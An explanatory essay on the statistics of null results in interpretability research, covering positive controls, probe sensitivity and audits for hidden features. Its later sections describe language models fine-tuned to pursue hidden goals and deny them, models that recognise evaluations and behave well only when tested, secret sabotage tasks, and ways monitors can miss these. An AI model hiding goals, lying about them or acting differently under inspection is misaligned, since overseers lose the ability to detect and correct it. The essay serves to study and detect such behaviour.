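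All of this evidence comes from the research programme of one author, Reblitz-Richardson, who established each kind of failure on only one or two of the four models. There is also no estimate of how many failures the checks missed. But the lesson from the moral directions holds however common the problem is. If a test does not recognise a known member of a group at some position, a low score at that position cannot show that another direction is not a member.

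### A power curve for planted signals

In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) tested for signs that a model had seen benchmark questions during training, and measured the test's sensitivity across a range of signal strengths. Braun trained a probe to separate 200 suspect questions from reference questions the model had not seen, then examined how the probe's accuracy changed from layer to layer. Because the two sets may differ in wording, Braun subtracted a baseline obtained by training a probe to separate two groups of reference questions.

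Braun planted signals in artificial activations from two simulators, one with independent layers and one that imitated several properties of real language models, such as correlated layers and occasional extreme values. At a strength of 1.5 on each simulator's scale, the test found the signal 86% of the time in the simpler simulator and 78% in the more realistic one. At 3, it found every signal, and below about 1 it usually missed them. The weakest signal the test would find 80% of the time corresponds to a rise of roughly one to two percentage points in the probe's accuracy between the model's input and the layer where accuracy peaks. Braun ran at most 60 simulations per setting, so a figure such as 78% has a margin of error of at least ten points.

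The sensitivity also depended on how the researcher split the reference questions for the baseline. The split is based on a surface property of the text, ideally one that tracks whatever distinguishes the suspect questions from the others. When Braun switched from a property that tracked this difference closely to one that tracked it loosely, power fell from 83% to 45%. The false positive rate stayed at or below 5%, so a researcher who checked only for false positives would not have noticed the loss.

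The simulations missed a source of variation that appeared in real models. Braun tested a 1.4-billion-parameter model that other researchers had deliberately trained on questions from the PIQA benchmark, with 7 or 50 copies of each question. The baseline varied between random splits, with a standard deviation 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the distribution Braun used to judge significance. If the two sources of variation are independent, the total standard deviation is 1.6 to 1.9 times the value used in the test, and the smallest detectable effect grows by about the same factor. When Braun accounted for the extra variation, the p-value of the one significant result rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

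The tests on these deliberately contaminated models therefore produced no detections. The researchers knew what was in the training data but not which internal features the model had formed, so these tests were not failed positive controls. A model could memorise a question repeated 50 times in training without forming a direction that means "familiar". Braun leaves open whether such a direction exists, and points out that nobody can yet convert the planted strengths into numbers of copies.

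### When the control itself fails

A case expected to be positive may not be, and a search's failure on it then reveals little about the search. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gives an example. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on two small Pythia language models and matched each latent with the next token that was most overrepresented when the latent was active. They then removed the latent's contribution from the model's activations. If the latent mattered specifically for that token, removing it should have worsened the model's predictions of the token more than its other predictions.

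The test found a specific effect for 45% of 405 latents, compared with 0.5% of control latents that were about as active but matched other tokens. The other 55% might have had no specific effect, or the test might have missed it. To find out, the researchers built a positive control for each token from the gradient of its logit, the direction in activation space along which that logit rises fastest. Removing this direction should clearly hurt the model's predictions of the token.

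| Model and layer | Positive controls detected | Positive controls with the wrong effect | Latents with a detected effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 79% | 0% | 24% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 100% | 0% | 54% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 7% | 93% | 42% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 55% | 19% | 58% |

At layer 8 of Pythia-410M, the test detected 42% of the latents but only 7% of the supposed positive controls. These controls were not positive cases, because removing the gradient direction usually harmed the model's other predictions more than its predictions of the chosen token. A test too weak to detect anything would have missed the latents too. The researchers reasonably excluded both layers of the larger model from their estimate of sensitivity.

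In the smaller model, the test detected 90% of the positive controls overall. The detection rate for latents with real effects is probably lower. The researchers used the same score to choose the layers with valid controls and to count detections, which favours layers with high detection rates. The gradient directions also affect the chosen token by design, while a latent's effect may be real but weaker.

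A second intervention suggests that removal missed some effects. The researchers switched latents on where they were normally inactive and checked whether this helped the model predict the matched token. It did for 100 of the 222 latents that had shown no specific effect when removed. However, this second test had no control latents, so it is unclear how many of the 100 effects were specific.

### A null result traced to the probe

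In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) looked for a feature representing where the option a model rejects would have led, which the model's answers cannot reveal. Each prompt described a small graph with two possible first actions, each leading through a series of states to a reward. The model only had to choose the better action. Sion then used a probe on the activation just before the answer to try to identify which of six candidates was the second state on the rejected path.

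Before probing a model, Sion checked that it could do the task, since a model that doesn't use the graph need not represent either path. Qwen3-4B chose correctly only 56% of the time even on easy two-step graphs, so Sion did not probe it. Google's Gemma-4-31B was right on all 60 two-step graphs and on 48 of 60 four-step graphs.

The probe did no better than chance on Gemma. To score, it had to be right on both graphs of a matched pair, which random guessing achieves 2.8% of the time (1 in 36). The probe scored 2.0% on 293 pairs, while a simple predictor that used features of the text and the model's choice scored 19.5%. This result could have been mistaken for good evidence that Gemma does not represent the rejected path.

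Later tests showed that the probe's design caused part of the failure. To choose among the candidates, the probe compared the activation with a fixed vector for each one, taken from the model's input embeddings before any context was processed. Sion used fixed vectors so that they could not contain hints about the solution. But with these vectors, a probe could not even reliably recover some labels printed in the prompt. A positive control on such labels before the main experiment would have revealed this weakness.

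When the vectors did include context, a probe could instead succeed even if the network didn't represent the rejected path, by working out the chosen path and finding the rejected state by elimination. Sion therefore built pairs of graphs in which the model's choice and the candidates' vectors were identical but the correct answer differed. A decoder that used only these would give the same answer for both graphs, so its accuracy could not average more than 50%.

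After passing its positive controls, the probe scored 52.1% (p = 0.18) on these pairs, across 141 families of graphs. This null result is far more informative than the first. The reported p-value implies a 95% confidence interval with an upper limit of about 55% if the test was two-sided, or 57% if it was one-sided. The experiment is good evidence that this probe could not identify the rejected state 60% of the time, but it can't exclude an accuracy of 53%. Sion draws no conclusion about whether the model represents the rejected path in some other way.

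### Testing whether an effect is negligible

An ordinary significance test checks whether an effect differs from zero, while an equivalence test checks whether it lies inside a band around zero that the researcher considers negligible. The researcher must set the band in advance, because anyone who has seen the result can choose a band wide enough for the effect to pass. At the usual 5% level, the effect passes if its whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the band.

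When researchers fine-tune a model on bad advice about one subject, it sometimes begins to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects as well, which they call emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in this way, and 27.7% of its answers were misaligned. Nadaf then repeated the training while removing a small set of directions that distinguish a reckless speaker from a cautious one, and the rate fell to 0.0%. As a control, Nadaf removed the same number of random directions instead, and the rate was 27.5%.

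The ratio of the control's rate to the original rate was 0.993, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.924 to 1.070 and a 90% interval from about 0.93 to 1.06. If Nadaf had decided in advance that a change of up to 10% was negligible, the control would have passed, because the 90% interval lies between 0.90 and 1.10. It would have failed with a limit of 5%, even though the estimate was almost exactly 1.

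Failures of this kind are common. Bilinski and Hatfield (2018), who discuss similar tests for the assumptions behind causal studies in *Nothing to see here?*, warn that they can have low power. The chance of passing depends on how wide the band is compared with the standard error of the estimate. If the true effect is exactly zero, the chances are:

| Distance from zero to the edge of the band | Chance of passing |
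|---|---|
| 1.5 standard errors | 0% |
| 2 standard errors | 28% |
| 2.5 standard errors | 61% |
| 3 standard errors | 82% |
| 4 standard errors | 98% |

In Nadaf's control, a band of 5% extends only about 1.3 standard errors from no change, so the test could not have passed with any estimate. It would have needed nearly five times as many prompts for an 80% chance of passing if the true effect were zero. Even with a band wide enough to give that chance, the test would pass only about 43% of the time if the true effect were halfway to the edge.

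This control is also limited because Nadaf drew only one random set of directions. The interval therefore covers variation between prompts but not between random sets. The random set matched the speaker directions in number but not in how much of the activations it removed. The result is good evidence that removing these particular directions made little difference, but weaker evidence about random directions in general.

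Nadaf also reports a null result without such a bound. The experiment tested whether an edit could reduce the model's general tendency to misbehave much more than its ability to depict a bad character on request, as it should if the two are separable. The standardised difference was −0.23, with an interval that included zero. Answers to the same prompt resemble each other, so the prompt is the more appropriate unit of observation. When Nadaf used that unit, the estimate became −0.30 and its interval extended beyond the equivalence band. The minimum detectable effect was also larger than the band. Nadaf therefore correctly describes the result as a failure to find a difference and does not claim that the difference is negligible.

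A minimum detectable effect is easy to misuse when comparing two results, because an effect just above the minimum and another just below it may be almost the same size. In an early analysis of 11 pairs of prompts, Reblitz-Richardson found that one patch had an effect above the minimum and another did not, and treated this as a difference in kind. An analysis of 23 pairs that compared the effect sizes directly supported only a difference in degree.

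### Planted controls for the shape of a loss

Positive controls can also test claims about geometry. One theory of emergent misalignment predicts that the model's loss barely changes when its weights move along the misaligned direction, which would explain why training moves the weights that way so easily. Near a minimum, loss usually grows with the square of the distance moved, but along an unusually flat direction it would grow with a higher power, such as the fourth.

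Nadaf estimated the power of distance with which the loss grows along several directions and got 2.00 each time. The same method returned 4.00 on an artificial loss built to grow as the fourth power. The method can therefore detect such a flat direction, so its failure to find one among the directions tested is convincing.

However, the control does not rule out a nearly flat direction. If the loss is ax² + bx⁴ and a is tiny but not zero, the loss still grows as x² close enough to the minimum. Ruling out this case requires measuring the curvature. Nadaf did this and found that the loss's total curvature was 6.9 times as large along the misaligned directions as along random ones, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

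### Interventions that could not have worked

Ablation and patching experiments also need a control for the possibility that an intervention may have no room to change the output. Reblitz-Richardson swapped activations between matched requests and measured the change in the model's tendency to refuse. The swap had a consistent effect in OLMo. In Llama-3.1-8B, the effects went in both directions and averaged close to zero.

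The patch itself worked, since it shifted Llama's moral judgments consistently. But Llama already refused between 83% and 100% of the harmful requests, which left almost no room for more refusals. Reblitz-Richardson then used the saved data to calculate what a larger experiment could achieve. The confidence interval for the ratio of interest ran from −2.3 to 4.9. No realistic number of extra prompts would have narrowed it enough, because prompts of the same kind would also have left little room for more refusals. A better experiment would use requests that the model refuses about half the time, or swap activations in the direction that reduces refusal.

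Reblitz-Richardson wrote the start of GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning on seven harmful requests so that it argued for answering them, but the model still refused all seven. When an event has not occurred in n trials, 3/n is a rough upper limit on its true rate, here 3/7 or 43%. In a series of increasingly strong arguments, the strongest persuaded the model in six of ten cases. This is consistent with the first result, because the 43% limit applies only to the first intervention and the requests used with it.

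An intervention can also be too small. Nadaf tried to remove misalignment from three fine-tuned models by subtracting the part of their weight changes that lay along the speaker directions. Misalignment did not fall, but that part made up only 0.3% of the total weight change. The experiment shows that this edit does not repair the models, but not that the speaker directions are unimportant, since removing them from the activations during training had prevented misalignment altogether.

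### Do planted features resemble natural ones?

Sensitivity measured on planted features applies to natural ones only if the two are about equally hard to find, and planted features are often easier. A researcher who shifts activations along one direction creates a feature that is linear, equally strong in every text where it is planted, and unrelated to everything else in the text. Natural features may have none of these properties.

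Even the choice of direction matters. Suppose an activation consists of two independent numbers, one with a standard deviation of 10 and the other with a standard deviation of 1. The best possible probe for a planted shift of length 1 has these accuracies:

| Direction of the shift | Separation in standard deviations | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Along the noisy number | 0.10 | 52% |
| Halfway between the two | 0.71 | 64% |
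| Along the quiet number | 1.00 | 69% |

In real activations, a few directions often hold much of the variance, so a direction drawn at random lies mostly among the low-variance ones, where a shift is easy to detect. If a natural feature lies along a high-variance direction, the planted signals will make the search look more sensitive to that feature than it is. Drawing the planted directions so that they vary like the activations, as Reblitz-Richardson did for random comparisons, would make the planted signals harder to detect and would probably make the control fairer.

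Networks with known circuits let researchers test a method on features that developed during ordinary training instead of being planted. Zhang and Nanda counted how many of GPT-2 small's three name mover heads each version of patching detected, which in effect measured each version's sensitivity to such features.

Such a benchmark can overstate a new method's sensitivity because researchers found the known components with similar methods. If a circuit has 20 components and earlier patching experiments identified 11, a new patching method that finds 10 of those 11 would appear to have a sensitivity of 91%, but its true sensitivity might be only 50%. The benchmark omits any component that every patching method misses. Researchers can avoid this by writing a network's weights themselves, so that they know every component, but such networks are usually much tidier than trained ones.

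Synthetic benchmarks for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have a similar limitation. The researcher generates artificial activations from a known list of features and checks how many the SAE recovers. The data usually contain sparse features that combine by addition, as SAEs assume. Bhalla and colleagues' method for finding curved features worked better on artificial data than on real models. If an SAE misses a feature under such favourable conditions, it will probably miss similar features in a language model, but a success is weaker evidence that it would find them there.

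A more realistic approach is to train a feature into a language model by fine-tuning it on examples of some unusual behaviour. The model then builds its own encoding of the feature, and the researcher knows what the training was meant to teach. But in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder and colleagues found that fine-tuning on one narrow subject leaves easily read signs of that subject in the activations, even on unrelated text. A method could succeed on such models by detecting these traces, and then fail on a feature that a model learned gradually from varied data. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data largely removed the traces, which suggests a simple way to build harder positive controls.

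Overestimating a search's sensitivity can greatly exaggerate what a null result shows. If a search finds 90% of planted features but only 50% of natural ones, with a false positive rate of 5%, a null result should lower a 30% belief that a natural feature exists to 18%. Using the 90% rate by mistake would lower it to 4%.

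## Claims that a whole model has no dangerous feature

A well-controlled search supports a narrow claim, for example that a linear probe would probably have found a signal of a certain size at layer 20. Someone deciding whether to release a model wants a much broader assurance, such as that the model has no hidden goal. One proposed way to get it is to list every feature in the model and check each one. The model passes only if every feature is understood and harmless. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) calls this approach enumerative safety and traces it to Anthropic's research on superposition.

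### What a list of every feature would need

Showing that a whole model has no dangerous feature would require a complete list of its features. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, estimated in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. Anthropic had used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find just over 30 million in Claude 3 Sonnet, or about 3% of a billion. If a dangerous feature were as likely as any other to be among those found, failing to find it would lower the estimated probability that it exists only from 30% to about 29%. The drop would be even smaller for a rare feature, since SAEs mostly capture common ones.

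The labels would also have to be right. Suppose an automatic labeller checks a billion features and wrongly marks one harmless feature in 1,000 as dangerous. Researchers would have about a million false alarms to investigate, and they would still miss any dangerous feature labelled as harmless. Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025 that even with a full list of a model's concepts, researchers would still have to work out what they all meant. He added that deception might not have a concept of its own and could emerge from many simple rules of thumb.

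Harmless features can produce harm in combination. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. A second copy of the model decided each case from the summary. Training rewarded the model for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language. This might require only a feature for nationality and a feature for critical wording, both of which any good language model needs. The harm would lie in the connection between them, and a billion features form about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs to check.

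A deception feature does not prove that a model deceives. A model that can follow the plot of a crime novel must represent lying in some way, so an honest model would have such a feature too. The useful claim is that the feature never influences what the model itself tells its users. Supporting that claim requires evidence about how the model uses its features, which a list of features does not provide.

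A dictionary can help to explain a false answer, as Templeton and colleagues showed with Claude 3 Sonnet. They asked the model to "forget" something, which it cannot do, and it claimed to have complied. Just before the reply, a latent for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active. However, the researchers already knew that the answer was false. To find unknown lies in this way, they would also need to know how often the same latent is active when the model is honest.

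### How reliable an inspection could be

Amodei's long-term aim is a "brain scan" with a high probability of revealing a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He does not ask for a complete list. He says Anthropic's goal is that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and he would bet strongly on a reliable scan within five to ten years. He wants to look inside models mainly because he thinks their behaviour is poor evidence about deception. He compares questioning a model about its honesty to asking someone whether they are a terrorist.

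Nanda once shared the hope of understanding nearly everything important in a model. In May 2025 he argued that interpretability would not reliably find deceptive AI, because researchers who found no deception circuit (a group of connected features that carries out a computation) could not rule out having missed one. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he agreed that deception could be in whatever small part of a model nobody understands. He did not think any other method could do better, and compared demanding a guarantee to asking for proof that a person will never betray you. He wants interpretability to be one of several imperfect safeguards.

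The two positions are closer than they sound because they concern scans with different sensitivities. The earlier examples used a 30% starting belief that a model has a problem and a 5% false positive rate. With those numbers, finding nothing lowers the belief to 15% if the scan detects 60% of problems, and to 0.05% if it detects 99.9%.

A scan that detects 60% of problems could be said to detect most of them and would be well worth having, but it would fall far short of the assurance that Nanda considers out of reach. Amodei could therefore reach his goal for 2027 even if Nanda is right.

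Amodei expects the method to become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI, whereas Nanda sees no realistic prospect of understanding enough of a model to give robust guarantees. In his December 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda called reverse-engineering a model to "say for sure there's no deception there" a narrow idea of how the field could be useful. His team now prefers tasks where it can measure whether a method works.

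Very high reliability would also be hard to demonstrate. To show with 95% confidence that a scan detects at least 99.9% of dangerous features, researchers would have to test it on about 3,000 models or situations known to contain one, with no misses.

### Running only the understood part

One reply to Nanda's argument is that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part. A deception circuit in the other 0.1% would then have no effect. With SAEs, they would replace each layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, so anything missing from the dictionaries would never reach later layers.

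This reply has merit because it removes the need for a complete list of features. The model would lose some ability if a feature were missing from the list, but that feature would no longer be an unknown danger. Without this step, a list that accounts for, say, 99.9% of the activations' total squared length gives little assurance. A feature that is active on one token in a million, and makes up a tenth of the activation's squared length when it is active, accounts for a ten-millionth of the total, so 10,000 such features could fit into the missing 0.1%.

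However, nobody is close to 99.9%. One researcher estimated in 2025 that the best explanations, which were of tiny parts of models, covered perhaps 20% to 50% of what they were meant to explain. A model reduced to the part that is understood today would perform much worse, so developers would have little reason to use it.

The reply also depends on correct labels. A reconstruction preserves the exact activity of each latent, and these numbers can carry information that the labels don't cover. Suppose a latent labelled "politeness" has an activity of 2.0 when the model is talking to a customer and 2.1 when it is talking to an inspector. Later layers could use the difference to make the model behave well only under inspection, even though every latent has a plausible label. And if the explanation is a very long list of small rules, someone could understand each rule and still fail to predict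 their combined effect.

### Too few certain examples of deception

To measure how often a detector catches deception, researchers need examples in which they are sure the model is deceiving someone. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers do not yet have enough of these examples. They are concerned about strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something.

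Strategic deception is hard to distinguish from a reflex. A dog that whines at the door and then runs out to play may understand that it has fooled its owner, or it may have learned only that whining opens the door. One test is whether the dog changes its behaviour when its owner is clearly sceptical. Researchers can vary a model's situation in similar ways, but many studies use models that probably have only the reflex, such as one fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users called Alice.

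A model may also be role-playing when it says something false. MASK, a benchmark for honesty, includes a prompt that casts the model as a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that everything was secure, but it also narrated its own posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked several models whether such prompts were likely in real use, the larger and newer ones mostly found them unconvincing. Gemini often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written them. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that asking the question may have raised the suspicion, so it is unclear what the models assumed when they answered the original prompts.

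A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they had a very hard time getting it to drop the claim. But it nearly always abandoned a character from MASK once they told it to stop role-playing. If the Qwen prompt really changed Gemini's belief about its identity, then "I am Qwen" was a mistake, not a lie, and a good lie detector should not have reacted to it.

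Such doubts can make a measured sensitivity almost meaningless. Suppose a detector flags 90 of 100 examples labelled as deceptive, but some of the 100 are really role-play. Its true sensitivity to deception depends on which examples it missed:

| Examples that are really deception | Possible sensitivity to deception |
|---|---|
| 100 | 90% |
| 60 | 83% to 100% |
| 20 | 50% to 100% |
| 10 | 0% to 100% |

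Smith and colleagues consider several ways around the problem. One is to use cases in which the model writes in its chain of thought (the reasoning before its answer) that it intends to deceive. These labels are usually clear, but they leave out models that deceive without writing down their plan, so a detector could score perfectly on them and still miss such deception. Another option is to look for statements the model believes are false, whatever its motive. These are easier to produce, but researchers must still establish what the model believes.

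### Probes for lies about hidden goals

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) took this last option in *Telling FIBS*. They trained probes on up to 152,980 transcripts, about half of which contained a statement the model should have known was false. In most of that half, the text alone was enough to identify the falsehood, for example because a tool had just returned a different result. They then tested whether the probes also caught lies that nobody could identify from the text.

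For one of these tests, the researchers used eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and to deny having it. One version invented citations when asked about AI safety, and another steered business customers towards a fictional cloud provider called Bird Labs. The researchers asked each model whether it had a particular goal. Answering "no" was a lie if they named its real goal and honest otherwise. They added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". The probe was a small transformer that read six layers at every token of the final exchange.

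They report an AUC for each model, the chance that the probe ranks a random lie above a random honest denial. The AUC was between 90.4% and 99.7% for five of the eight models, but how much a null result shows depends on the probe's sensitivity, the share of lies it flags, at a chosen false positive rate. Hollinsworth and colleagues give the sensitivity for Bird Labs at a false positive rate of 2%. For the other models, one can estimate it from the AUC by assuming that the scores for lies and honest denials are normally distributed with equal spread. The last column shows how far one unflagged denial would lower the probability that the model has the goal, starting from 30%.

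| Model and condition | AUC | Sensitivity | Belief after no flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird Labs, business customer | 99.7% | 94% (measured) | 3% |
| Lowest of the five best models | 90.4% | 42% (estimated) | 20% |
| Two models with gender-related goals | 81% and 83% | 21% and 24% (estimated) | 26% and 25% |
| Model trained to underperform at maths | 63% | 6% (estimated) | 29% |
| The same model, shown an example of its behaviour | 93% | 51% (estimated) | 18% |
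| Bird Labs, free user | 75% | 2% (measured) | 30% |

Even a probe with an AUC of 90% could easily miss more than half of the lies at this threshold. The estimates are rough. For free users of the Bird Labs model, the same method would have given an estimated sensitivity of 14%, while the measured sensitivity was 2%.

The low score for the maths model may not reflect a flaw in the probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues present evidence that the model did not necessarily believe it had the goal when they asked. Once the conversation contained an example of the hidden behaviour, the AUC rose from 63% to 93%. A model can act on a tendency it is unable to report, in which case its denial is false but not a lie.

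Two details make the good results less reassuring. First, the researchers kept only lies that a monitor had flagged from the model's chain of thought. The probe had no access to this reasoning, but it might still do worse on lies that the chain of thought doesn't reveal. Second, a much simpler method did about as well. It compared the probabilities that the model gave to admitting and denying that it had lied, and its median AUC over the eight models was 91.3%, against 90.8% for the probe.

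The study also shows that a null result can quickly become outdated. Seven of the eight models came from earlier work by Cooney and colleagues, who had concluded that probes were ineffective in this setting. A larger training set and a more flexible probe produced high scores on most of these models, which shows that the earlier result was due more to the probes than to the models.

### The same model under another condition

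The Bird Labs model was trained to pursue its goal only when the system prompt, the developer's instructions at the start of a conversation, identified the user as a business customer. With free users, it behaved like the original Qwen model. When a business customer asked about its goal, it denied having one, and the probe flagged 94% of these lies. When a free user asked, it gave the same denial, but the probe flagged only 2%, the same as its false positive rate. With free users, then, the probe's failure to flag a denial was no evidence about whether the model had a hidden goal.

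Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model takes on a different persona with free users, and that this persona "believes" it has no hidden goal. If so, the probe correctly indicated that the model was not lying at that moment. But anyone who concluded that the model had no hidden goal would have been wrong. A more sensitive lie detector would not have helped them; they would have had to test the model as a business customer.

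An auditor of a real model does not know which condition matters. Suppose a hidden goal is active on one prompt in 1,000, and an auditor runs a probe as good as the best one in the table on 1,000 random prompts. On average, the goal would be active on one of those prompts. At a false positive rate of 2% per prompt, the probe would also raise about 20 false alarms. To keep the chance of any false alarm in the audit to 5%, the rate per prompt would need to be about 0.005%. If the scores are normally distributed, the probe's chance of detecting the goal on a prompt where it is active would then fall from 94% to about 39%.

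The whole audit would have only about a 32% chance of detecting the goal, so finding nothing would lower the estimated probability that the model has it from 30% to 22%. If the goal were active on one prompt in a million, the audit would almost certainly not include a prompt that activates it, but a service with 10 million requests a day would receive about ten such prompts daily.

These calculations assume that nobody has tried to hide the goal. If the model or the people who trained it have deliberately hidden it, any search that does not anticipate this is less likely to find it. Cryptographers have also proved, under standard assumptions, that some planted behaviours cannot be found by any efficient test.

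A probe is better placed to detect harm when it monitors a model at work, because it reads the activations while the model is doing whatever would cause the harm. In SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model has an ordinary task and sometimes a secret harmful one, the best probe reached an AUC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the best monitor that read only the model's actions. With the largest Qwen model and a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a monitor based on another language model, Kimi K3.

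The models in this test were instructed to carry out the secret task, so Smith and colleagues' objection about instructions and role-play applies here too. For a second test with longer tasks, Hollinsworth and colleagues also had to ask specifically about "a hidden side task" to avoid too many false alarms. That works when the monitor's designers know what kind of misbehaviour to expect. Such a monitor can support the claim that the probe flagged none of these actions, but not the claim that the model would never misbehave in this way, which also covers situations that were not monitored.

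### Audits of models with planted problems

Researchers can also estimate sensitivity by testing the whole process of investigation, including the people who carry it out. At Anthropic, one group deliberately gave a language model a hidden goal, and several other teams, some with access to an SAE, tried to find out what was wrong with it. Amodei reports that multiple teams succeeded and that some of them used interpretability tools productively. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that most teams found the goal and that a team with the SAE won.

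This is good evidence that an SAE can help skilled people find a planted goal quickly, but a handful of teams is too few to estimate precisely how often they would succeed. Even if five out of five teams had found the goal, the true success rate could plausibly be as low as 55%. The difference between the two teams that split over time zones suggests that the people mattered as well as the tool.

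The teams also knew that there was a hidden goal to find, which an auditor of an ordinary model would not know. A team with this knowledge will keep searching after three days of finding nothing, but an auditor without it has to decide when to stop and call the model safe. A better test would mix models with and without hidden goals and record how often the teams cleared a model that had one, because that error matters most for a claim of absence.

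Evidence is mixed on whether tools for examining a model's internals improve audits. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which access to these tools did not help an AI agent audit other models. An agent may use the tools less well than an experienced researcher would, so this result does not contradict Anthropic's exercise.

### When a model recognises the test

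Internal methods can also help when a test of behaviour finds nothing. Nanda recounts that when Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, the rate was 0%. But the model had recognised that it was being tested, which it did much better than earlier models. Anthropic's researchers took the difference between its activations on prompts that described a test and on prompts that described a real user. After they subtracted this direction from the activations, the model no longer seemed to think it was being tested, and they could try the evaluations again.

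How much such a repeat can show depends on how well the edit works. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real situations but never in a situation that it recognises as a test. Researchers run 100 test prompts:

| Prompts still recognised as tests | Chance of seeing any misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0% |
| 90% | 39% |
| 50% | 92% |

Reducing recognition by half would therefore turn a useless test into a fairly sensitive one. But a model that no longer mentions being tested may still recognise the test, so researchers need a way to check the edit. They could train a model to misbehave only when it believes nobody is testing it, and see whether the edit brings out the behaviour. The edit might also change the model in other ways. A clean result would then apply to the edited model and only indirectly to the one the public uses.

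At this stage, Amodei opposes a law requiring companies to scan their models, because it is not clear what the law should specify. He would instead require companies to disclose how they use interpretability to test models before release. If a company reported finding no internal sign of deception, readers would need to know which conditions the search covered. A search of the Bird Labs model that covered only free users would have supported the same report.
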